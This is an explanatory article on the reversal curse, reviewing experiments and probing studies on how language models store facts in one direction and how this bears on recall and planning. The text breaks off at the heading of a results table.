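# What one-way recall failures reveal about how language models store knowledge and plan with it

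## How a language model learns and retrieves a fact

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to answer a question that needs a fact in the opposite order from the one it learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and illustrated it with the actor Tom Cruise. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, correctly named Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name him when given her name. Across a wider sample of celebrities, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time.

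The same fact answers both questions, so researchers have treated the failure as evidence about how language models store what they learn. If the weights store relations in a form that works in only one direction, then reasoning that needs the other direction might also fail, and so might some kinds of planning. But a wrong answer is an observation about output. Using it to draw conclusions about storage requires some understanding of how training puts a fact into a model and how a prompt retrieves it.

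In a forward query, the model must name the entity that came second in the training text, and in a reverse query, the one that came first. For Cruise, these labels rest on a guess by Berglund and colleagues that sentences naming the celebrity first are more common, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text. The usual claim that a model trained on "A is B" should also learn "B is A" is shorthand. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) specifies that a fair reverse query uses the inverse relation. The reverse of "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" is therefore "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise", since swapping only the names would make the statement false.

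### Next-token training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the step. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, and the training procedure then shifts the weights to make the correct token more probable.

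For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the training loss measures how well the model predicts one token from the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens always come from the real text, even where the model would have guessed wrong. This is called teacher-forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) stresses the difference between teacher-forcing and ordinary use, where the model continues from its own earlier output.

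Facts enter the weights as a by-product of training the model to predict the next token. One of the textbook's examples is the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". To predict the last words well, a model has to connect the title with the author, and training strengthens that connection. The model is also trained to predict the title, but only from the words before it, which don't include Woolf's name. It has to learn to predict the title from the author through other sentences, which name the author first. The web contains plenty of these for a famous book, but far fewer sentences that name a film star's mother before the star.

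Berglund and colleagues call this kind of weight update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and does not account for a later need to predict A from B. They offer this as a sketch of an explanation, not a proof, since neural networks regularly do things that no single training sentence taught them, such as answering a question in wording that was not in their training data. The objective does not train the reverse direction, but experiments are needed to show whether the network learns it anyway.

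### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the information a model is given when it is used, mainly in the prompt. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) tested models on prompts that contradicted what they had memorised, and found that they relied on their weights more often as the prompts grew longer.

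The reversal curse affects only knowledge stored in a model's weights. In one version of their experiment, Berglund and colleagues put the fact in GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples, and had the model restate it in reverse. They tested four model sizes in both directions. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight combinations and 96.67% in the other, which used the smallest model. Even a small model of that generation could therefore reverse a statement in its prompt, so a general inability to invert relations is a poor explanation for the failure in the Cruise case.

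### The parts of a transformer

The reason for the contrast becomes clearer from the design of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector that it received. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying these networks, writes the two steps for layer *l* as

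$$x^{\,l,\text{mid}} = x^{\,l} + \text{attention}(x^{\,l}), \qquad x^{\,l+1} = x^{\,l,\text{mid}} + \text{feed-forward}(x^{\,l,\text{mid}}).$$

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block moves information between positions. At each token, it reads only the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), and many researchers think it is where a model looks up facts, rather like a table of keys and values.

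When the fact is in the prompt, the order of the two names hardly matters, because the question comes after both and the model can attend to either. When the fact is in the weights, only one name is present, and the model has to produce the other from what its layers add to that name's vector. Training on a sentence with Cruise first trains the layers to predict Pfeiffer from Cruise's vector, but not Cruise from Pfeiffer's.

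The layers also run in a fixed order. A result computed in layer 20 can influence layer 21 and those above it, but not layer 10, at any position. Suppose the weights for looking up a fact about a person are in the lower layers, but the model identifies the person only halfway up. By then, the lower layers have already run. The model can get around this by writing out the person's name, which then becomes input and is processed from the first layer. The same weights can therefore supply a fact at one point in a computation but not at another.

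### Looking inside

Studies of how models store facts use three basic tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, which are the vectors the model computes as it processes text. The property might be whether a noun is singular or plural, or the topic of the next sentence. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. A weight edit changes the model's weights, usually to replace one fact with another, so that researchers can test which answers change as a result.

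Probes are the easiest of these tools to run and to overinterpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing work of the late 2010s with cataloguing much of the information present in activations, but warn that its presence has to be interpreted with care. A model can carry information at one point in the text without using it there, as Ma and Rui found in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They trained probes on three families of open models as the models completed rhyming couplets. In all three families, the probes could decode the coming rhyme at the break between the lines. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations at that point, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, turned out to depend on them. The other models, some of them larger, took their rhyme from the last word of the first line.

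### What a failed reverse query might mean

A fact counts as stored here if it is present in the weights in some form, even if no prompt retrieves it. People have used the reversal curse to support three different claims about storage, and often conflate them.

The boldest explanation is that the model doesn't store the reverse fact. On this view, training on "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" creates a link in the weights from Cruise to Pfeiffer but none from Pfeiffer to Cruise. If so, no rewording of the question should help the model name Pfeiffer's son, and no probe should find Cruise in the activations that her name produces.

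A weaker claim is that the model stores the reverse fact but can't retrieve it: the weights connect Pfeiffer to Cruise, but the question does not activate that connection. Berglund and colleagues concede that their tests cannot entirely rule this out. A language model learns to predict what people write, not what is true, so it could in principle have inferred the reverse statement and still give it a low probability as text. If the fact is stored, a better cue or a little more training should bring out the answer.

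The remaining claim is about form: the model stores the fact in a way that some computations can use and others cannot. A printed telephone directory is a fair comparison. It contains everything needed to find out whose number a given number is, yet the only way to do so is to read through the book until the number turns up. Asking whether the reverse entry is "in" the directory gets no clear answer until one says what kind of search the reader can perform. The same holds for probabilities. Write A for the child and B for the mother, and let A′ range over everyone who might be the child. By Bayes' rule,

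$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A'} P(B \mid A')\,P(A')}.$$

A model with perfect forward knowledge of every candidate, and an estimate of how often each one comes up, therefore has all the information needed to answer the reverse question. But it would have to run the forward lookup for every candidate and compare the results, and next-token training doesn't specifically reward learning such a procedure. If the question names Cruise as one of several options, the search takes only a few forward lookups.

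These claims predict different things, but failure on a reverse query is consistent with all of them. Success is ambiguous too, because a model can answer both questions and still have learned them as two facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had fixed the reversal failure and found little sign that a single representation of the fact served both directions. Their measurements were consistent with separate entries for the forward and reverse links.

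### Planning

Planning means choosing an early token because of a later goal. A system that emits one token at a time can do this if its activations already represent what comes later and that representation affects the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to output both the goal word later and a context that fits it.

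Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan ahead. In the simplest case, the models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an" because the noun will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Switching off the internal features that represented the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in models that had failed made it more likely, so these features influenced the choice of article.

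The second condition excludes cases where a model represents an answer early but the answer doesn't affect the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", but this is not a plan, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. A model can also fail to use an answer that should affect an earlier word. Some of the smaller Qwen models could work out that one dog was left in a sum about dogs, but they didn't use that number to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

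Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. The best-known case is a couplet that Anthropic studied in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, altered activations at the end of the first line in 23 open models and found that both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with about one billion parameters or more. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's first line to Gemma-2-2B and found that features for the rhyming word mattered only at the last step, which they call improvisation. The two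 groups disagree partly because they use different criteria. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that represents a specific later word, while Maar and colleagues accept a general rhyme sound. Altering activations at the end of the first line may also just change what the next line has to rhyme with, so the changed words in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning than the changed rhyme.

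Hanna and Ameisen call a goal's influence on the words before it "backward planning". This differs from a reverse query, in which a model must read a stored relation from its second entity to its first. A model doesn't have to do that to get from a job description to "accountant", and from there to "an". It does have to when a chain of stored facts is the only connection between the starting point and the goal.

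Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle that isolates the situation. In a path-star graph, several separate paths of equal length leave one central node, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The task is to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a decision, and nothing near the centre indicates which path is right. Working back from the goal requires no decisions, because each node has only one neighbour closer to the centre. The easy solution is to trace the path back from the goal, then write it in reverse. To do this, the model has to compute the last tokens of its answer before it can output the first.

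Bachmann and Nagarajan put the whole graph in the prompt, where attention can read a link from either end. If a model had instead learned the links from training text, each with the node nearer the centre first, every step back from the goal would be a reverse query, and a model with the reversal curse would fail at the first one. It could still plan by following every path outward from the centre to find the one that reaches the goal. That method needs no reverse queries, but the work grows with the number of paths, and the network has to finish all of it before writing the first step.

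## Experiments that trained a fact in one order and asked for it in the other

GPT-4's training text is unpublished, so the Tom Cruise example can't settle what a model learns from a fact it has seen in only one order. Berglund and colleagues therefore used fictitious people in their main experiment. They had GPT-4 invent names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small set of new sentences about them. Because the people were fictitious, the researchers controlled every sentence that linked a name to its description, and the order in which the two appeared.

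### Invented celebrities

The training set had 30 facts with the name always first, 30 with the description always first, and 30 that appeared both ways round, in separate texts. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 texts in all. The two-way facts were there to teach the model that facts of this kind can be turned round. The test covered only the one-way facts, using ten prompts per fact that were not in the training set, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

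| Order in training | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% accuracy is partly a result of strict marking, since a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. Strict marking could also partly explain the 0.1% accuracy, where the reverse query asks for a description, but not the 0.0%, where the model only had to produce a name.

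Accuracy can miss a weak link stored in the weights, because it records only the model's top choice. If training had raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after her description from one in a million to one in a thousand, another name would still have been more probable, and accuracy would have stayed at zero. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. Even a weak link should give the correct name a higher log-probability on average, if it affects the output at all.

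They ran this comparison on three fine-tuned copies of each of four sizes of GPT-3 and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. With only 30 names per run, the test could have missed a small effect. Even gaps of almost one unit on the log scale, a factor of about 2.6 in probability, were not significant. But the gaps don't suggest a weak link, because the random name was slightly more probable than the correct one in 11 of the 12 runs.

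This result makes it less likely that the model stores the reverse fact and merely fails to retrieve it. A stored reverse fact would have to have no visible effect on the model's probabilities, averaged over ten differently worded prompts. That is possible, and the researchers themselves warn that a model may have inferred something it doesn't output. But their argument is about the model's predictions, whatever it may have inferred. People who write "A is B" often also write "B is A", sometimes in the same document, so a good predictor of human text should give either sentence a higher probability after learning the other. GPT-3 did not do this for the new facts.

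The failure also did not depend on one choice of settings. Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. They also enlarged the training set to 40,000 texts, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. The smallest GPT-3 then correctly answered 99.9% of forward queries about description-first facts and none of the reverse queries. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the celebrity test on a newer model, Gemma-3 4B, which Google released in 2025, and again found reverse accuracy near zero after next-token training. Reverse accuracy rose when training also made the model predict the first entity.

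### Instructions and real people

A smaller experiment by Berglund and colleagues found the same effect with instructions, so it is not limited to names and descriptions. They trained some Llama-1 models on sentences of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*" and others on "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", which asks for the same behaviour. The training set held 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, 1,000 of which also appeared as worked examples, and the researchers tested the models on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. The researchers attribute even the 7% to chance, because a model that repeats answers from training will sometimes give one that fits the question.

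The test on real people, which gave the figures of 79% and 33% for GPT-4, is much harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. Its correct answers gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, in case it named a sibling of the celebrity, and counted a pair as a success if at least one answer was correct. The 33% is therefore the success rate on facts that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

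Without the training data, though, no one can say that GPT-4 had learned these facts in only one order. The two questions also use names that differ in how often they appear in text. Cruise's name appears in far more texts than Pfeiffer's, so some of the gap could come from Pfeiffer's name being a weaker cue.

GPT-4 may also have withheld answers it could have given. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which could lead it to decline questions about a celebrity's mother. The prompt could have had the same effect, since one of its worked examples answered a question about a little-known woman with "I don't know". To check, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which had received no such training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. This resolves the concern about privacy but not the one about training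 data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gap occurred in a widely used model of 2023 than that GPT-4 stored its facts in one direction.

### Tracing an answer back to its training texts

The experiment with invented celebrities avoids these problems but is less realistic. It fine-tunes a finished model on a few thousand artificial sentences, and pretraining might store facts differently. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead took pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters and estimated how much a given training text would change the probability of a given answer.

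An influence function estimates this without retraining the model. If *f* is the log-probability of the answer, θ the model's weights and *L* the training loss on a text *z*, the influence of that text is

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The right-hand part describes how training on *z* would move the weights, and the left-hand part measures whether that movement makes the answer more likely. *H* measures how sharply the overall training loss curves as the weights move. A high score means that learning the text would also help the model give the answer.

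Grosse and colleagues found that the training texts with the most influence on a model's response to "The first President of the United States was" all contained a similar phrase followed by the name George Washington. They then wrote test sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded sentences kept a high influence as long as the name came last. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, though they still had some.

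The researchers then deleted the words about Astrobia from the name-first sentence, and its influence hardly changed. The remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. Seeing the name made the model a little more likely to write it, but the sentence taught the model nothing about who held the office, at least for a question that gave the office and asked for the name. They found the same pattern with gleem, a made-up substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

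The effect extended to translation. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Reversing the order usually cut the influence at least tenfold. In one example printed in full, the influence score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the influence left after the reversal may have come from the mere presence of Mandarin.

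Grosse and colleagues suggest that the model's lower layers process words it has read and its upper layers process words it is about to predict, so an update to one set of layers does not carry over to the other. They caution that their method, influence functions, describes small changes around the final weights and could miss a reorganisation of the network during training that linked the two orders. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions itself, since weights can change without a change in behaviour.

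General inaccuracy in the influence scores is unlikely to explain the Astrobia result, because the important comparison is between versions of one short sentence, and the errors would have to depend on word order. The objection about behaviour is harder to answer with influence scores alone, but the GPT-3 experiment measured behaviour directly and found the same asymmetry. The two studies have different weaknesses, so explaining away their agreement would require a separate fault in each.

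### The same facts in the prompt and in training

In the control by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 only had to reverse the one relevant fact in its prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model had to draw the fact from thousands of training texts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity data either through fine-tuning or by putting the entire training set in the prompt.

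For each description, they checked whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than three wrong ones, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The original model scored near chance. It scored nearly perfectly when the training set was in its prompt, but near zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

A model with no link from the description to any name should still be right a quarter of the time on a test with four options, so a missing link alone can't explain a score near zero. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always picked names it had been trained to write after a description, whatever the description was. It had learned which names belong in that position, and the correct name was never among them. The same habit probably contributed to the zero in Berglund's table, so that figure shouldn't be read as a direct measurement of a missing link. The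 likelihood comparison is more trustworthy here because the random names were nearly level with the correct name. If they had the same advantage, we would expect them to beat it by a wide margin.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from its prompt to improve its training data. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". In another version, the prompt contained all the training documents, and the model wrote out what followed from one of them given the rest. After fine-tuning on the enlarged set, the model answered reversed questions about the celebrity data about as accurately as it did with all the training documents in its prompt. On some other tests, fine-tuning on the enlarged set gave better results than putting the documents in the prompt.

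This is a practical remedy, but it doesn't show that a model can reverse a fact stored in its weights. The reversal took place in a prompt, before training, and the model then learned the reversed sentence like any other. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences made the training more effective. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when a document has already stated a fact, the model can predict a restatement from the earlier text, so the restatement changes the weights little.

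In-context reversal also has limits. On a set of 100 comparisons between nonsense entities, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. The researchers suspected the vocabulary, so they replaced the names in the celebrity data with nonsense words. Accuracy with the whole training set in the prompt dropped markedly. On some tests of logical inference, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. A model given the facts in its prompt still has to find the right sentence in a long text.

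In one setting, models given ordinary fine-tuning did answer reverse queries correctly more often than chance. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, again replacing the real words with nonsense ones. The facts in these articles supported one another, as facts about the world do. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which is enough to make "eagles are a type of bird" a good guess. A correct answer to a reverse query can therefore come from related facts, without any reverse link.

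Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Latent learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch on two versions of a larger nonsense world and asked questions with 64 options. In one version, related facts gave strong hints about the answer, and the models handled reversals fairly well. Accuracy was lower in the other version, where the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one and shared most of its associations.

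### Facts a model can recite but not use

The 30 two-way facts in the GPT-3 experiment may have been too few to teach a model that relations have inverses. Lampinen and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on a world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data included all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse. An eighth of the training sequences put both directions side by side. They tested the model on the 200 missing reversals.

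Ninety-nine per cent of the facts had thus appeared in both orders. The model had clearly learned the pattern, since it could recall the 200 facts forwards and could reverse a fact placed in its prompt. It still scored close to zero on the missing reversals, which required it to recall a fact from memory and reverse it.

The researchers connect this with latent learning, a term from experiments on rats in the 1920s to 1940s. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water in a maze, apparently uninterested. When it was hungry and put back in the maze, it went straight to the food. It had learned something that was useless to it at the time but that it could later use for a new purpose. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training by next-token prediction usually fails to produce this kind of learning, and that the reversal curse is one example of that failure.

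Another of their experiments supports the broader reading because it involves no reversal. They generated 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data contained every codebook in full, along with messages encoded with most of the entries. For some codebooks, a few entries appeared in the definition and never in an encoded message. The model could recite those entries when given the codebook's name and apply them when the codebook was in the prompt, but it failed to encode messages with them from memory.

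The model had certainly stored the entries, since it could write them out. The definition also listed them from input to output, the direction that encoding needs, so the obstacle was the change of task. This is direct evidence that a network can store a fact in a form that works for one kind of prompt but not another, and it suggests that direction is one case of a wider restriction.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the model did very well on the missing reversals and the unused codebook entries when they added a few old training examples to the prompt, at least one of them relevant. They did this during both training and testing. Irrelevant examples didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches of text, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved example.

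Retrieval also depended on a skill that the model had to learn from sequences showing both directions of a fact together. When the researchers removed those sequences, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the right text in the prompt. Without the equivalent sequences for codebooks, it was about 6%. The set-up was also ideal, because the researchers chose the relevant example themselves, whereas a working system would have to find it.

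The same study included a task closer to planning, in which an artificial agent learned to walk through fixed mazes to named objects. Each maze held 20 objects, but only 15 served as goals during training, and the agent passed the other five many times on its way elsewhere. When one of those five became the goal, the agent did much worse than on the 15 trained goals. Retrieved episodes from the same maze improved its performance significantly, but it remained far below its level on the trained goals. Recovering a single fact from a retrieved text is apparently easier than working out a long series of moves from a retrieved episode.

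## Synthetic biographies and where a fact ends up in the weights

Models also fail to use facts they can recite from ordinary prose. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, found that a model could reproduce a person's biography word for word and still not answer a question about where that person worked. Every question gave the name and asked for a fact, the same order as in the biography, so reversal did not cause the failure. They then used probes to investigate how the model had stored the facts.

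### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

The synthetic biographies described 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a main subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. These attributes were random, except that the employer determined the employer's city. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence was built from one of about 50 templates. One person, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. In the basic version, each person had one biography, the sentences always came in the same order, and the full name appeared only in the first sentence.

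Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on these texts from scratch, so the model couldn't have picked up the answers elsewhere. Their main model followed GPT-2's design and had 124 million weights. After pretraining, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had seen biographies of the people in the other half but no questions about them. Fine-tuning taught it how to interpret the questions, but it had to get the answers from the biographies.

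The pretrained model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it answered questions about the people in the training half almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the held-out people averaged 9.7%. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which directly followed the name in every biography and had an accuracy of 33%. A model with 682 million weights failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the data.

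Accuracy rose when the training data included several different versions of each biography:

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings per person, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, in random orders | 96.6% |

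Training lasted equally long for every model, so a model given five biographies per person saw each one about a fifth as often as a model given one. Varying the order of the facts helped more than varying the wording. Shuffling each biography only once didn't help, because each person's facts still came in a single order.

Only some of the people needed varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though they still had one shuffled biography each. The model had apparently learned a way of storing biographies that carried over from one group to the other. Reversal does not carry over like this. The model that Lampinen and colleagues trained on nearly every fact in both directions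 still couldn't reverse the rest from memory.

Accuracy also improved when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining. It reached 86.6% on the held-out half, even with one biography per person in a fixed order. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. How a model stores a fact therefore depends on the other training data as well as the wording of the text.

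### Two probes

The first probe tested how early in a biography the model's activations contained each attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li fed a biography into the pretrained model and stopped at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At each point, they trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations to predict all the attributes still to come. They kept the network's layers fixed but allowed a small adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

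Suppose the probe is used to predict Anya's employer, Meta, which is the fifth attribute in her biography. If it succeeds just before the first attribute, the model has produced the employer from little more than her name, but the model may have needed the other attributes if the probe succeeds only just before the word "Meta".

With one biography per person in a fixed order, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the position just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100% for every attribute from the first position.

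The training objective explains the difference. In the fixed order, the model always sees the birth date and birth city before it has to predict the employer. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 possible cities, so the two together nearly always identify one person out of 100,000. The model can learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton works for Meta, without connecting Meta to Anya's name. This is enough to recite the biography but not to answer the question, which contains only the name. If the sentence about the employer sometimes comes first, the model has seen only the name at that point, so it has to learn to predict the employer from the name.

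Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by shuffling the biographies but keeping some sentences in ordered pairs so that, for example, the university always came before the subject of study. The probe was much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared. The model still used whichever earlier attribute was reliably available.

The first probe still depends on the biography's wording, because phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" may help the model recall a fact. The second probe therefore used only the person's full name as input, between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier was trained to predict all six attributes from the last layer's activations at the end marker. As in the first probe, the model's layers stayed fixed, but the adjustment to the input vectors was somewhat larger.

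This probe's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions about held-out people. Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer these questions when the name alone was enough for the probe, but it rarely helped otherwise.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the successful models as storing attributes on the name. The phrase means that the weights produce the attribute when the network processes the name, and the probe detects the result in the activations. The name is not a physical location in the weights. Finding which layers produce the attribute takes other methods, such as causal tracing, which measures the effect of disrupting and restoring activations.

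### How training connects a fact to a name

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process during training. They adapted the biographies so that every sentence contained the full name, and tested each person's facts in sentence templates the model had never seen used for that person. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, before it began to learn who had which attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

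To find out what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at various stages and made a new model use them while it trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They conclude that the model spends the plateau learning to attend to the name when it predicts an attribute. Until it does, the corrections from a wrong prediction are spread over irrelevant words and hardly reach the name. This supports the account of the fixed-order biographies, where training did not require a stronger connection with the name.

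But researchers disagree about why rewording helps. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the benefit to reduced overfitting. When models saw the same text repeatedly, performance improved for about 20 exposures, levelled off, and then fell sharply. Paraphrases prevented the fall, but so did larger training batches, which mixed in more general text at each step. Paraphrasing gave no consistent advantage with batches of 1,024. With small batches, it helped models of seven billion parameters or more but slightly harmed a model of one billion.

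Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and hundreds of passes over the data, so overfitting may have contributed to their result, but it doesn't explain everything they found. Their models were far smaller than the one that paraphrasing harmed, and the models gained a great deal from shuffling sentences alone. Diluting the repeated biographies with text from Wikipedia and books, instead of the celebrity biographies, also failed to solve the problem. Rewording may matter less in large-scale pretraining than their figures suggest, but the effect of sentence order on the probes is harder to attribute to overfitting.

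*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) challenges a broader reading of the result, that facts learned by rote are useless for later questions. The researchers first made models memorise associations with a relation token, then fine-tuned them to give that token a meaning, and the models could generalise from what they had memorised. The two findings need not conflict, because a single association contains no other attributes for the model to rely on instead of the name.

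### Could the probes have learned the answers themselves?

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy might reflect what it learned in its own training. The standard check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's vectors can't contain these made-up labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

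$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have achieved much of its tagging accuracy by memorising words.

Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they may be too unlike real language, because they give a word like "love" the same label every time even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective of those compared when measured with control tasks, while another test gave the opposite result. Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*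 (2025).

Allen-Zhu and Li report no control task, but their design provides much of the same protection. A footnote implies that they trained the probes on half of the people. If they tested the probes on the other half, as they did with the questions, memorisation could not have helped, because employers were assigned at random and knowing one person's doesn't help predict another's. They also used the same kind of probe on every pretrained model. If the probe could work out the attributes without the model's help, it should also have succeeded on the models trained with fixed-order biographies, but it did not succeed on those.

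The adjustable input vectors leave more room for doubt because they change what the network receives. A successful probe shows that the fixed layers can turn a slightly altered name into the right attribute, but the unmodified model might not produce that attribute from the bare name.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the weights either. The models trained on fixed-order biographies could recite the employers, so the employers must have been in their weights, but the probe found no link from the name to the employer.

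### Using a fact without writing it down

Even when a probe can read an attribute, the model may only be able to state it, not use it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and fine-tuned it on direct questions. It could then name held-out people's birth dates with nearly 100% accuracy and their subjects of study with 98%. They next fine-tuned it on questions that needed one more step, such as whether a person was born in an even month.

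For other questions, they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Communications scored 28 and music 99. The model had to compare two people's scores, subtract one from the other, or give the remainder when a score was divided by five. In one condition it answered directly. In another it first wrote out the stored fact, such as "October" or "Communications". The table gives accuracy on held-out people after fine-tuning on questions drawn from 50,000 others:

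| Question | Chance | Answering directly | Writing the fact first |
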